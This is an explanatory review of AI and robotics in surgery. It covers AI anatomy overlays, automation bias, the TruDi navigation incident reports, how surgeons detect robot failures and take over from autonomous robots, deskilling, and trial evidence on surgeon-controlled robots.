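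In the trial of eight patients, the software worked in six operations and failed to start in two because of a fault in the computer's start-up settings. In the first operation, it drew part of the safe entry zone over a carotid artery. The team retrained it between operating sessions, and by the last operation the carotid outlines were more accurate and steadier. The retraining used data from all 110 earlier patients, including the 13 from the test, so the scores in the table are for an earlier version of the software than the versions used in surgery.

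The AI caused no complications, though six operations can reveal only very common ones. The design also limited the AI's influence. According to the trial's registry entry, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces, the team planned to show the output to trainees and nurses on tablets, not to the lead surgeon. In the actual operations, it appeared on a second monitor only after someone pressed a foot pedal, and the main screen never changed.

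### Missed dangers and false alarms

Advisory software can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and the same drawing error can cause either, depending on what the outline marks. An outline that extends too far around an artery is a false alarm that makes the surgeon avoid some harmless tissue, whereas a safe zone that extends too far can lead the surgeon to cut into tissue that isn't safe.

The London software had a sensitivity of 13.6% in the test, so it left most of the carotid area unmarked. This is dangerous if the surgeon takes unmarked tissue to be safe. An overlay that shows a small part of an artery could be worse than no overlay, because the surgeon may assume the software has found the whole artery.

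False alarms do less immediate harm, but surgeons who see many of them may start to ignore the real ones. Cosma and colleagues describe a system that searched 499 short clips for the main bile duct, with the help of a fluorescent dye. It found the duct in 465 of the 468 clips that showed it, but also marked a duct in 25 of the 31 clips that did not. Its accuracy was 94.4%, but software that reported a duct in every clip would have scored 93.8%.

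Average overlap scores can hide the most dangerous errors. Suppose the true safe zone is a square 10 mm on each side, with an artery along its right edge. One program draws its outline 1 mm inside the square all the way round. It marks 64 mm² of the 100 mm², so its Dice score is 2 × 64 / (64 + 100), or 78%. Another program marks the whole square, plus an area of 2 mm by 5 mm over the artery. Its score is higher, at 2 × 100 / (110 + 100), or 95%, even though it marks part of the artery as safe.

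Developers could report the farthest the safe outline crosses into a dangerous structure, and in how many operations it crosses into one. A confidence figure on the screen is not a substitute for these measurements. The London system averaged the network's estimated probabilities over the whole area it outlined. If the probability was 95% over 90% of that area and 60% over the other 10%, which lay over an artery, the screen would still show 92%.

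### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alert, against other available evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* notes that people may fail to act when no alert comes. For example, a surgeon who would normally stop to check for an artery might carry on because the software has not flagged one.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

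| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Because the comparison is between correct and incorrect suggestions, part of the gap may reflect help from the correct ones rather than harm from the incorrect ones. Still, although experience gave some protection, very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong.

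Real automated advice has also misled clinicians. In a study cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Ten percent of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

There is less evidence on surgeons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* reports a study in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery cases, then saw experts' answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of their ratings from positive to negative and 2.59% from negative to positive. Their first ratings had more often been too lenient than too strict, but they were judging written answers rather than advice given during an operation.

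In *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery* (2024), Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues in London asked 24 medical students, trainees and experts to outline the sella on six images, then to revise their outlines after seeing the AI's. The average Dice score rose from 70.7% to 77.5%. Students gained the most, from 66.2% to 78.9%, while experts barely improved, from 73.4% to 74.5%. Nobody made a second attempt without the AI, so some of the gain may have come from looking again.

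Outlines got worse on 22.2% of the students' images and 16.7% of the experts', which the averages don't show. In an experiment on gallbladder videos, overlays changed 26.9% of surgeons' answers, and reviewers judged 70% of the changed answers safer. The other 30%, or about 8% of all answers, were no safer than before and may have been worse.

One possible remedy is to show surgeons how reliable each AI-drawn outline is. In *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*, 64 clinicians outlined the sella on video clips, with AI help that was deliberately made worse on some clips. About half of them also saw confidence labels and an explanation of the model. When the AI was at its worst, this group rated their trust in it at 3.00 out of 7, compared with 3.67 in the other group. Their outlines varied less but were not significantly more accurate on average.

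None of these experiments took place during surgery, where people have less time to think but more evidence to check. The London team used its overlay at a stage when surgeons also routinely consult scan-based navigation and an ultrasound probe that detects blood flow. A surgeon who uses both has a good chance of noticing that a "safe" outline covers an artery. That protection would weaken if the overlay replaced those checks or if surgeons lost the ability to work without it.

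### The TruDi reports

TruDi is a navigation system for ear, nose and throat surgery, including operations on the sinuses, which lie close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries. It went on sale in 2018 without AI. Its sensors and tracking hardware locate an instrument on the patient's CT scan, according to The Hearing Review.

In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added two features based on machine learning to its TruDi surgical navigation system. According to Acclarent (2021), TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the patient's scan so that the system can alert the surgeon when an instrument approaches one. TruPath shows the shortest route that does not cross bone.

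Reuters investigated the reports that followed, in an article reprinted by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in about three years before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. The later reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025, and most allege that TruDi gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another's skull. Two more patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

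Both stroke patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One of them alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the system or its AI and any injury. It said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

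Adverse event reports rose from about three a year to about 25, but this does not establish that the AI caused harm. Such reports are often incomplete, and several may describe the same incident. They also do not show how many operations used TruDi. If surgeons' use of the system grew by the same proportion, the rate of reports per operation would not have changed. The two strokes are not fully independent evidence, because the same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations.

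The most common complaint also seems to concern an older part of TruDi, the tracking and registration that determine where the instrument appears on the scan. Neither AI feature, as Acclarent describes them, calculates that position. Navigation can be wrong even without AI. *Semi-Quantitative Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (Allen, Talmadge and Citardi, 2024) notes that surgeons report errors of more than 3 mm, although published studies have found errors below 1 mm.

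The AI could still have contributed to the injuries. A wrong label on the scan could have prevented a warning, the update could have affected other parts of the software, or surgeons could have trusted the screen more because it had AI. Investigators would need the records of each operation to determine which of these happened. Allen and colleagues used TruDi's logs to reconstruct the positions it had calculated in 20 patients. A similar analysis of the injury cases, along with their scans and labels, could help show whether the displayed position was wrong, the AI had mislabelled the anatomy, or the surgeon had misread a correct display.

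## Supervising the machine and taking back control

Under supervised autonomy, as Yip and Das define it, the robot makes the movements while a surgeon oversees the operation and gives high-level commands. This is safe only if the surgeon can step in before a mistake injures the patient. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, every participant expected the surgeon to be physically present even while the robot operated. Participants also mentioned the risk that surgeons might rely too much on the robot.

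Animal experiments provide little evidence on whether a surgeon could step in quickly enough. In the rabbit appendix operations, the surgeon never had to take control from the policy while it was operating. Yee and colleagues report that the policy applied electric current for 3.0 to 4.6 seconds per animal, so a surgeon who saw it burning the wrong tissue would have had very little time to react.

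### The stages of a takeover

To take over, the surgeon has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, regain the controls and act. If an instrument is 10 mm from an artery and moving toward it at 5 mm/s, the surgeon has 2 seconds to do all of this. The illustrative times in the table add up to 2.5 seconds, so the instrument would reach the artery half a second before the surgeon had finished.

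| Stage | Time | Distance the instrument has moved by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the instrument is off course | 0.8 s | 4 mm |
| Understanding what is wrong | 0.6 s | 7 mm |
| Deciding what to do | 0.3 s | 8.5 mm |
| Regaining the controls | 0.5 s | 11 mm |
| Acting | 0.3 s | 12.5 mm |

The instrument reaches the artery while the surgeon is still regaining the controls.

Any of these stages can take longer. Automation bias can make a surgeon slow to doubt a robot that has performed well so far. Understanding is harder with a learned policy because it usually displays no plan for the surgeon to compare with its movements. To regain control of a console robot, the surgeon may have to look into the display, grip the hand controls and wait while the software realigns them with instruments that have moved in the meantime. Spoken corrections, which SRT-H accepts, avoid those steps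 but are also slow.

Stopping the robot is quicker than taking over, because a surgeon can press a pedal without knowing exactly what is wrong. In the example, noticing, deciding and pressing take 1.4 seconds, during which the instrument moves 7 mm. The robot also takes time to respond. Yee and colleagues measured a delay of 85 milliseconds in their robotic arms, followed by a gradual response with a time constant of 205 milliseconds. If an arm responds to a stop command in the same way, it travels another 5 mm/s × 0.29 s = 1.45 mm and stops about 1.5 mm short of the artery.

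Human control is not always safer. On the day of the rabbit operations, the instruments strained against the port by more than 5 mm, the limit for aborting, only while a person was teleoperating them. When the policy controlled the instruments, the strain never exceeded 0.84 mm.

### Giving the surgeon more time

A surgeon can prevent contact only if

d > v × T

where d is the distance to the structure at risk, v is the instrument's speed and T is the time the takeover needs. Designers can therefore slow the instrument down or keep it farther away. With a takeover time of 2.5 seconds and a distance of 10 mm, the speed has to stay below 4 mm/s. At 5 mm/s, the distance has to be more than 12.5 mm, which is often impossible around the gallbladder, where the ducts and arteries lie close together.

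Average takeover times are a poor basis for these limits. If one takeover in 20 takes longer than 5 seconds, an instrument 10 mm from an artery must move at less than 2 mm/s for the surgeon to take over before it reaches the artery the other 19 times. Yee and colleagues set their controller's limit at 50 mm/s. At that speed, an instrument covers 10 mm in 0.2 seconds, so no surgeon could have stopped a sudden movement toward something that close.

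Moving slowly throughout would make operations much longer, and SRT-H was already about 41% slower than a surgeon. A robot could instead slow down only near blood vessels, but its software would have to locate them, which it may not do reliably. The London pituitary system left most of the carotid area unmarked in its test.

The robot can also wait for approval before each step, as STAR did in live pigs each time before it fired the needle. The surgeon can then take as long as necessary to look. If each approval took five seconds, SRT-H's 17 tasks would take only 85 seconds longer. But the surgeon can check only what is visible beforehand. A clip can still slip as it closes, and after a hundred good proposals a surgeon may look less carefully at the next one.

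Software can also stop the robot without waiting for a human to react. This works only if the patient is safe while the robot is stopped.

### When stopping is unsafe

A bone-milling robot can usually stop without making matters worse, but an instrument that freezes in soft tissue may continue to do harm, for example when the patient's breathing moves the tissue against it.

| What the robot is doing | What may happen if it freezes | A safer response |
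|---|---|---|
| Pulling on bowel | The tension continues and rises with each breath | Reduce the tension gradually, then hold still |
| Pressing on a bleeding vessel | The pressure may slip as the tissue moves | Keep up the pressure and call the surgeon |
| Suctioning blood | Blood covers the camera's view if the suction also stops | Keep the suction on |
| Closing a clip | A half-closed clip can slip off | Finish closing it if the position is right; otherwise reopen it |
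| Cutting with electric current | The tip keeps heating one spot | Switch off the current first, then hold still |

A safe pause therefore has to be different for each step, and some pauses require the robot to judge the situation correctly. If the robot stopped because its software could no longer interpret the camera picture, the software can't reliably judge whether a clip is in the right place. Switching off a current or limiting force is more dependable because it needs only simple sensors.

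Sometimes the team has to remove the robot. *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* reports simulations in which a patient's heart stopped during a robotic operation. Detaching da Vinci from the patient took 20.8 seconds on average, compared with 41.0 for another robot. Over three rounds of practice, the average time to start chest compressions fell from 58.2 to 31.8 seconds. These robots were teleoperated, but an autonomous robot would obstruct the team in the same way.

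### How a robot can request help

A robot that detects its own difficulties can request help before the surgeon notices them. One method is to train several networks on the same demonstrations and measure how much their outputs differ. The networks usually produce similar movements on familiar images but diverge on unfamiliar ones. Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, used four networks to insert a needle in a simulator. Their design returns control to the surgeon when the outputs differ by an unusually large amount, but they tested only the detection, not the handover.

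The system was good at detecting a badly placed camera but slow to detect a dropped needle, which the robot's arm and the artificial tissue mostly hid from view. In the run that Empleo and colleagues show, the needle fell at step 8 and the alarm came at step 30.

Disagreement between the networks can also be harmless. If two networks steer left around a vessel and two steer right, the software measures high uncertainty even though all four movements may be safe. It then averages them, which could steer into the vessel. Averaging a surgeon's command with a robot's carries the same risk.

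In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a network on successful demonstrations to learn how the camera image normally changes after a given series of robot movements. During a task, the network scores how far the actual image departs from that pattern, and a score above a threshold triggers an alarm.

The researchers set the threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs. If a new successful run is similar to those, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 20. This guarantee does not apply to a patient whose tissue looks or moves differently.

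Huang and colleagues tested the detector on 320 failed and 80 successful runs of four tasks, two in a simulator and two on a da Vinci research robot with synthetic tissue. With a camera mounted at the instrument's wrist, it detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. With a fixed camera, it detected only 46.2% of failures. Its detection rate in ordinary keyhole surgery may be closer to the lower figure, since surgeons rely on one camera that views the instruments from a distance. Even with the wrist camera, it detected only 87.8% of the failures that the policies produced naturally, compared with 98.7% of those the researchers induced.

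On average, alarms came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. An instrument moving at 5 mm/s travels 4.9 mm in that time, so an automatic stop would leave about 5 mm to spare in the artery example. If the alarm only alerted the surgeon, who then needed 1.7 seconds for the remaining stages, the instrument would travel 13.4 mm and hit the artery. The delay also varied widely. On the research robot, the detector took 0.07 seconds to respond to a lost grip on tissue but 1.7 seconds to respond to a frozen camera picture, a fault that a simple dedicated check could catch.

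Designers must balance missed failures against needless requests. If each of 17 steps had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, about 35% of operations would include at least one. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more failures.

Improving the robot makes each alarm less likely to be real. With the wrist camera's figures, about two-thirds of alarms are real if 5% of steps fail, about 28% if 1% fail, and less than 4% if 0.1% fail. Surgeons may therefore come to ignore the alarms.

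Both methods detect situations unlike the training data, so they can miss danger that looks familiar. A robot that smoothly clips the wrong duct may produce ordinary pictures and confident movements. Software can also fail on images that ought to count as unfamiliar. The network that Yee and colleagues had trained to track the stage of the operation jumped to the final stage within a median of 10.6 seconds on rabbit cadavers. Recognising unusual anatomy therefore requires a separate check on which structure is which, and for now surgeons mostly do that themselves.

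Returning control to the robot carries a similar risk. *AutoIntervene* (2026), a study of general-purpose robots, evaluated how well software switched control from robot to operator and back. The picture could look normal again before the robot's next movement was suitable, so the software had to check both. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), also on such robots, recorded how the person's movements differed from the robot's during each intervention and used the differences to train a correction, which could make requests for help less common over time.

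### Studies of attention and takeover

Studies that time surgeons taking over from an autonomous robot are hard to find, and most surgical studies measure something narrower. *Comparison of Reaction Response Time between Hand and Foot Controlled Devices* (Pfister, Lue and colleagues, 2014), for example, tested how quickly 47 medical professionals released hand and foot switches while looking through a microscope. The participants were simply reacting to a signal they expected and did not have to work out what had gone wrong.

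Automation can reduce workload when it works. The review *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025) describes a ten-person study on a da Vinci research kit in which automatic camera control lowered workload and shortened a task by about 25%. The figures don't show whether participants used their spare attention to watch for errors.

One spinal surgery system monitors the surgeon's attention. In *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human-Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement* (2024), the robot adds force to the drill while the surgeon concentrates. When the surgeon is distracted, the robot stops adding force but keeps the drill in line. This suits drilling, because the drill then advances only if the surgeon pushes it. It would be dangerous for a robot holding a bleeding vessel to hand control to a distracted surgeon. The study had only three participants.

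The study with equipment closest to that of robotic surgery used a da Vinci console, but for a driving task. In *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Nagy, Drexler and colleagues (2020) connected the console to a driving simulator and tested emergency handovers. Takács (2020), who presented the results, reported takeover times similar to those in earlier driving studies and a slight improvement with repetition.

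Mean takeover times in those driving studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72, according to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025). Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and usually more slowly when busy with another task. Surgeons may be faster because they are already watching the operation, or slower because a bleeding artery is harder to interpret than a stopped car.

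Driving researchers also tend to give people more warning than a surgeon might get. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) gave its 37 participants 4, 8 or 12 seconds, at least twice the surgeon's two seconds in the example. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), which concerns drones, cites a driving study in which an early sound made people look back at the road sooner. The paper also recommends explaining why the person needs to take over. A surgical robot might announce "grip slipping" several seconds before it stops, if its software can predict the problem that early.

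People may also fail to step in even when they have time. In pilot tests reported in *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024), operators supervised a machine's conversations and could take over whenever one was breaking down. Nearly half never did, even during long silences. The researchers suspected that operators were reluctant to interrupt, and redesigned the system to prompt them. A surgeon has far stronger reasons to intervene, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will use a stop button just because they have one.

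### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people. Operators therefore keep the hardest cases but lose the routine work that used to prepare them for those cases. Someone who takes over when the machine fails needs more skill than an ordinary operator.

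If a surgeon removes 100 gallbladders a year and a robot clips the duct and artery in the 90 easiest operations, the surgeon clips them by hand only ten times, always in difficult anatomy. Surgeons trained before the robot arrived can draw on years of practice, but the next generation may not have that experience. Bainbridge warned of a similar problem in automated plants, which were relying on skills that later operators would lack.

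She also argued that people are badly suited to monitoring. Even a motivated person cannot watch closely for much more than half an hour if hardly anything happens. And if a machine is used because it performs better than the operator, the operator may have no good way to judge whether it is performing correctly.

How much of this applies to surgery depends on the robot. The rabbit policy ran for at most 34 seconds at a time, too short for attention to fade. STAR took an average of 62 minutes to join a pig's bowel, long enough for Bainbridge's concern about attention to apply, although its requests for approval kept the operator involved. Either robot could leave surgeons out of practice, since even a half-minute step takes skill to do by hand.

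### Detection rates after exposure to AI

Some evidence on whether doctors lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a flexible camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors accustomed to this help performed without it.

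Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

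The centres assigned AI by date, but the before-and-after comparison was not randomised. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that heavier workloads could explain the fall. He also doubted that doctors with about 27 years' experience would lose skill in three months, and thought they might instead have changed their habits.

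Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences in patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that other differences between the patients probably remained. Zhou also noted that the study had not recorded how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and doctors who hurry find fewer growths.

The study's figures for examinations with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations, also lower than the 28.4% before the AI was introduced, although chance could explain the difference. If the doctors had only become careless when the AI was off, the rate with AI should not have fallen. Either their skill declined so much that the AI could not make up for it, or the patients or working conditions had changed as well.

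The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a longer study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and analysed more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Unassisted detection did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the study team included developers of the AI, and the doctors were not beginners, who may be most vulnerable to deskilling.

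*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, reports that doctors found larger adenomas more often without the AI than with it, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the AI may draw attention to trivial growths. However, the study did not assign AI at random, so the patients may have differed despite the matching.

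These studies make a loss of skill plausible but do not establish it. They also test less automation than autonomous surgery would involve. The colonoscopy AI only marks the screen, and the doctor still handles the instrument. A surgeon who hands a step to a robot also loses practice in the movements.

### Training surgeons who supervise

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told Scientific American in 2026 that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now". The study suggests investigating AI that explains its output and "cognitive forcing", which makes doctors think through a case instead of just accepting the machine's answer. For example, a surgeon could point out the cystic duct before the robot displays its choice.

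Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or else practise on a simulator. In surgery, a hospital could reserve some routine operations for manual work. Surgeons would then keep the easy cases that build skill, but if the robot eventually performed the step better than they could, the patients in those operations would receive worse care so that surgeons could practise. Simulators avoid that problem, though Bainbridge pointed out that they can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen.

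The resuscitation exercises suggest that even three rounds of practice can make a team faster. Similar exercises for autonomous robots could include unannounced failures, false alarms, and cases where stopping would harm the patient. They could also be used to measure the missing takeover times. If a hospital's slowest supervisors needed 5 seconds to take over, the hospital could limit the robot to 2 mm/s within 10 mm of an artery, or require approval before the robot came that close.

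## What trials and incident reports show about patient outcomes

Much of the case for surgical robots rests on precision. In *Robot Assisted Radical Cystectomy with intracorporeal urinary diversion versus Open Radical Cystectomy*, Catto, Khetrapal and colleagues describe the promise as better results for patients through smaller incisions, clearer vision and greater precision. Researchers have tested this promise almost entirely on robots that a surgeon controls throughout, such as da Vinci and Mako. These trials can show whether better instruments help patients, but not whether a machine can safely make a surgeon's decisions.

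### Precision, accuracy and benefit

Precision is how closely repeated movements agree, and accuracy is how close they come to the target. Suppose the planned angle for a cut is 90°, and a robot makes five cuts at 93.0°, 93.1°, 92.9°, 93.0° and 93.0°. A surgeon working by hand cuts at 88°, 92°, 90°, 87° and 93°. The robot is far more precise but less accurate, missing by 3° on average compared with the surgeon's 2°.

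Benefit is what the patient gains, such as less harm, better function or a longer life. If any cut within 4° of the plan works equally well, all ten cuts benefit patients equally. Accuracy also helps only if the plan is right, because a robot that closely follows a poor plan produces a poor result.

### Knee and hip replacement

The strongest evidence on joint replacement comes from RACER-Knee, a trial published in the Lancet in August 2026. The University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes* reports that researchers randomly assigned 339 patients at ten British hospitals to surgery with the Mako robot or with standard instruments. All 33 surgeons had used Mako before. Neither the patients nor the staff who assessed them knew which operation each patient had received. To conceal this, everyone had the same CT scan beforehand, and surgeons made sham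 cuts on the shin where the robot's tracking pins would have gone, according to Vaishya's *RACER-Knee Trial* (2026).

The main outcome was the Forgotten Joint Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher the less a patient notices the artificial joint. A year after joining the trial, patients averaged 49.2 with the robot and 50.2 without it. HealthDay's *Robotic arm assisted TKR offers similar outcome to conventional TKR* (2026) gives an adjusted difference of 1.5 points in favour of standard instruments, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.5 points in their favour to 4.5 points in the robot's favour. The researchers had looked for a difference of 12 points, and they could rule out a benefit that large from the robot but not a small one. Pain and walking were also similar, and 16 patients in each group had a serious adverse event.

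Operations with the robot did match the surgeons' plans more closely. The angle between hip, knee and ankle differed from the plan by 2.0° with the robot and 2.8° without it. This difference measures accuracy, because it compares the result with a target, though the University of Warwick calls it greater precision.

A difference of 0.8° may be too small for patients to feel. Edward Davis, who co-led the trial, gave another explanation, which is that surgeons need to understand better where the ideal position for a knee replacement is. If the plan is typically 3° away from the best alignment for the patient, and this error is independent of the error in carrying it out, the combined error is √(3² + 2.8²) = 4.1° with standard instruments and √(3² + 2.0²) = 3.6° with the robot. The robot would then reduce the error in carrying out the plan by 29%, but the combined error by only 12%.

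A benefit to a few patients may also have little effect on the average. Vaishya suggests that robots may mainly prevent the small number of badly placed implants. If a robot prevented a poor result in 5% of patients, and each of them scored 30 points higher, the average would rise by only 1.5 points, which a trial of this size could not detect. No randomised trial has yet shown such a benefit.

Robotic operations took 10.5 minutes longer on average and cost about £950 more, which made them poor value for the National Health Service over the first year. The researchers will follow the patients for ten years, and robotic surgery could prove better value if implants placed with the robot last longer. Surgeons already use robots for 6% of knee replacements in the UK, 16% in the US and 42% in Australia.

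Unlike RACER-Knee, a randomised trial by Bollars, Nathwani and colleagues, *Imageless handheld robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty showed better clinical outcomes*, reported an advantage at one year for a handheld robot that works without a scan, though they described their results as preliminary. Different robots may have different effects, but RACER-Knee deserves more weight because it has complete one-year results and careful masking.

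Comparable evidence on the hip robots now in use is hard to find. In the older German trial of ROBODOC, more patients in the robot group had dislocations, even though the robot placed the stems more accurately.

### Rectal cancer

In the standard operation for cancer in the middle or lower rectum, the surgeon removes the bowel and the envelope of fatty tissue around it, ideally in one intact piece. The surgeon must work deep in a narrow pelvis, close to the nerves that control the bladder and sexual function. A tear in the envelope or a cut too close to the tumour can leave cancer behind. Better control of the instruments can therefore improve outcomes more directly here than in knee surgery.

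ROLARR, the first large trial, randomly assigned 471 patients at 29 sites in ten countries to robotic or ordinary keyhole surgery. The main outcome was how often surgeons had to switch to open surgery, a sign that the operation was difficult. They switched in 8.1% of operations with the robot and 12.2% without it (Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues, 2018, *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR*). The odds ratio was 0.61 (a figure below 1 favours the robot), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.31 to 1.21, so the results were compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a small disadvantage.

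Robotic surgery showed little advantage on other outcomes. *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?* (Geropoulos, Massias and colleagues, 2025) reports that robotic operations took 51 minutes longer and cost about $1,100 more, while bladder and sexual function were similar six months later.

Surgeons could join ROLARR after only ten robotic rectal operations. The typical patient's surgeon had done about 50 with the robot and 91 by ordinary keyhole surgery, so the trial partly compared a method surgeons were still learning with one they knew well. Corrigan and colleagues estimated how the result changed with practice. The figures below are for a surgeon with 91 previous keyhole operations.

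| Surgeon's previous robotic operations | Odds ratio for switching to open surgery | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.43 to 2.17 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.27 to 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.84 |

In this model, each doubling of robotic experience roughly halves the odds ratio. The estimates are uncertain because surgeons switched to open surgery in only 47 operations and experience was not randomly assigned. However, every surgeon had to operate on both groups, and a generally more skilful surgeon would probably have done better with either method, so a real learning effect is the more likely explanation.

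A trial conducted while surgeons are still learning to use a robot underestimates the results that experienced surgeons can achieve with it. The trial may still be a fair guide to what patients can expect at a hospital that has just bought a robot.

The REAL trial, run at 11 experienced Chinese centres, avoided this problem by admitting only surgeons who had completed their learning curve. It published its long-term results in 2025. *Robotic vs Laparoscopic Surgery for Middle and Low Rectal Cancer* (2026), a summary from the European Society of Coloproctology (ESCP), reports that cancer returned in or near the pelvis within three years in 1.6% of the robotic group and 4.0% of the keyhole group. At those rates, using the robot instead of keyhole surgery would prevent about one such recurrence for every 42 patients.

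At three years, 87.2% of patients in the robotic group were alive and free of cancer, compared with 83.4% in the comparison group. Overall survival was 94.7% in the robotic group and 93.0% in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year after surgery, patients in the robotic group also reported better urinary function, and men in that group reported better sexual function.

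These are the best results from any large trial of surgeon-controlled robots, but they depend on only about 33 recurrences, estimated from the percentages. *Robot-assisted radical surgery for colorectal cancer* (2026) randomised 1,240 patients but analysed 1,171, leaving out 69, about twice the number who had a recurrence. The exclusions may have been reasonable and evenly spread, but a few recurrences among those patients could have changed the result noticeably.

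In *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026*, Silva-Vaz, Cruz and Tralhão (2026) add that trials like REAL compare expert surgeons using each method, so the surgeon's contribution is hard to separate from the robot's. They favour robotic surgery for these cancers at experienced centres and expert keyhole surgery elsewhere. That is a sensible reading of REAL, but it leaves open how a hospital can gain experience without giving some patients a less experienced surgeon.

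*Resection quality and oncologic outcomes after robotic versus laparoscopic total mesorectal excision* (Gosavi, Smith and colleagues, 2026) combined REAL with three smaller randomised trials, for a total of 1,952 patients, and rated how certain each result was.

| Outcome, per 1,000 patients | Ordinary keyhole surgery | Robotic surgery | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer within 1 mm of the edge of the removed tissue | 66 | 39 | High |
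| Tissue envelope removed complete | 883 | 921 | High |
| Switch to open surgery | 31 | 13 | High |
| Complications after surgery | 204 | 222 | Low |
| Cancer back in or near the pelvis within three years | 42 | 19 | Moderate |

Technical results improved and recurrences fell, as expected if cleaner removal prevents the cancer from returning. But the pooled analysis does not independently confirm REAL, which supplied 60% of all the patients and 77% of those followed for recurrence. All four trials took place in China or South Korea, and the analysis did not include ROLARR, which also enrolled patients with tumours higher in the rectum. Complications were less common with robotic surgery than without it in REAL (16.1% compared with 22.9%), but more common in the Korean COLRAR trial (12.0% compared with 8.3%).

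### Bladder removal and the comparison group

The iROC trial tested robotic bladder removal at nine British cancer centres. Its 338 patients had either robotic or open surgery, and its main outcome was the number of days each patient spent alive and out of hospital in the 90 days after the operation. The ASCO Post's *Postoperative Outcomes With Robot-Assisted vs Open Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer* gives these results:

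| Outcome | Robotic surgery | Open surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Median days alive and out of hospital | 82 | 80 |
| Blood clots | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| Wound complications | 5.6% | 16.0% |
| Cancer recurrence, after a median of 18.4 months | 18% | 16% |
| Death from any cause, over the same period | 14.3% | 14.7% |

After adjustment, the robotic group gained 2.2 days (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.9). These patients also reported better quality of life at five weeks, but not after 12 weeks. The investigators called the clinical importance uncertain. Patients may reasonably value fewer clots and wound problems, even if they go home only two days sooner.

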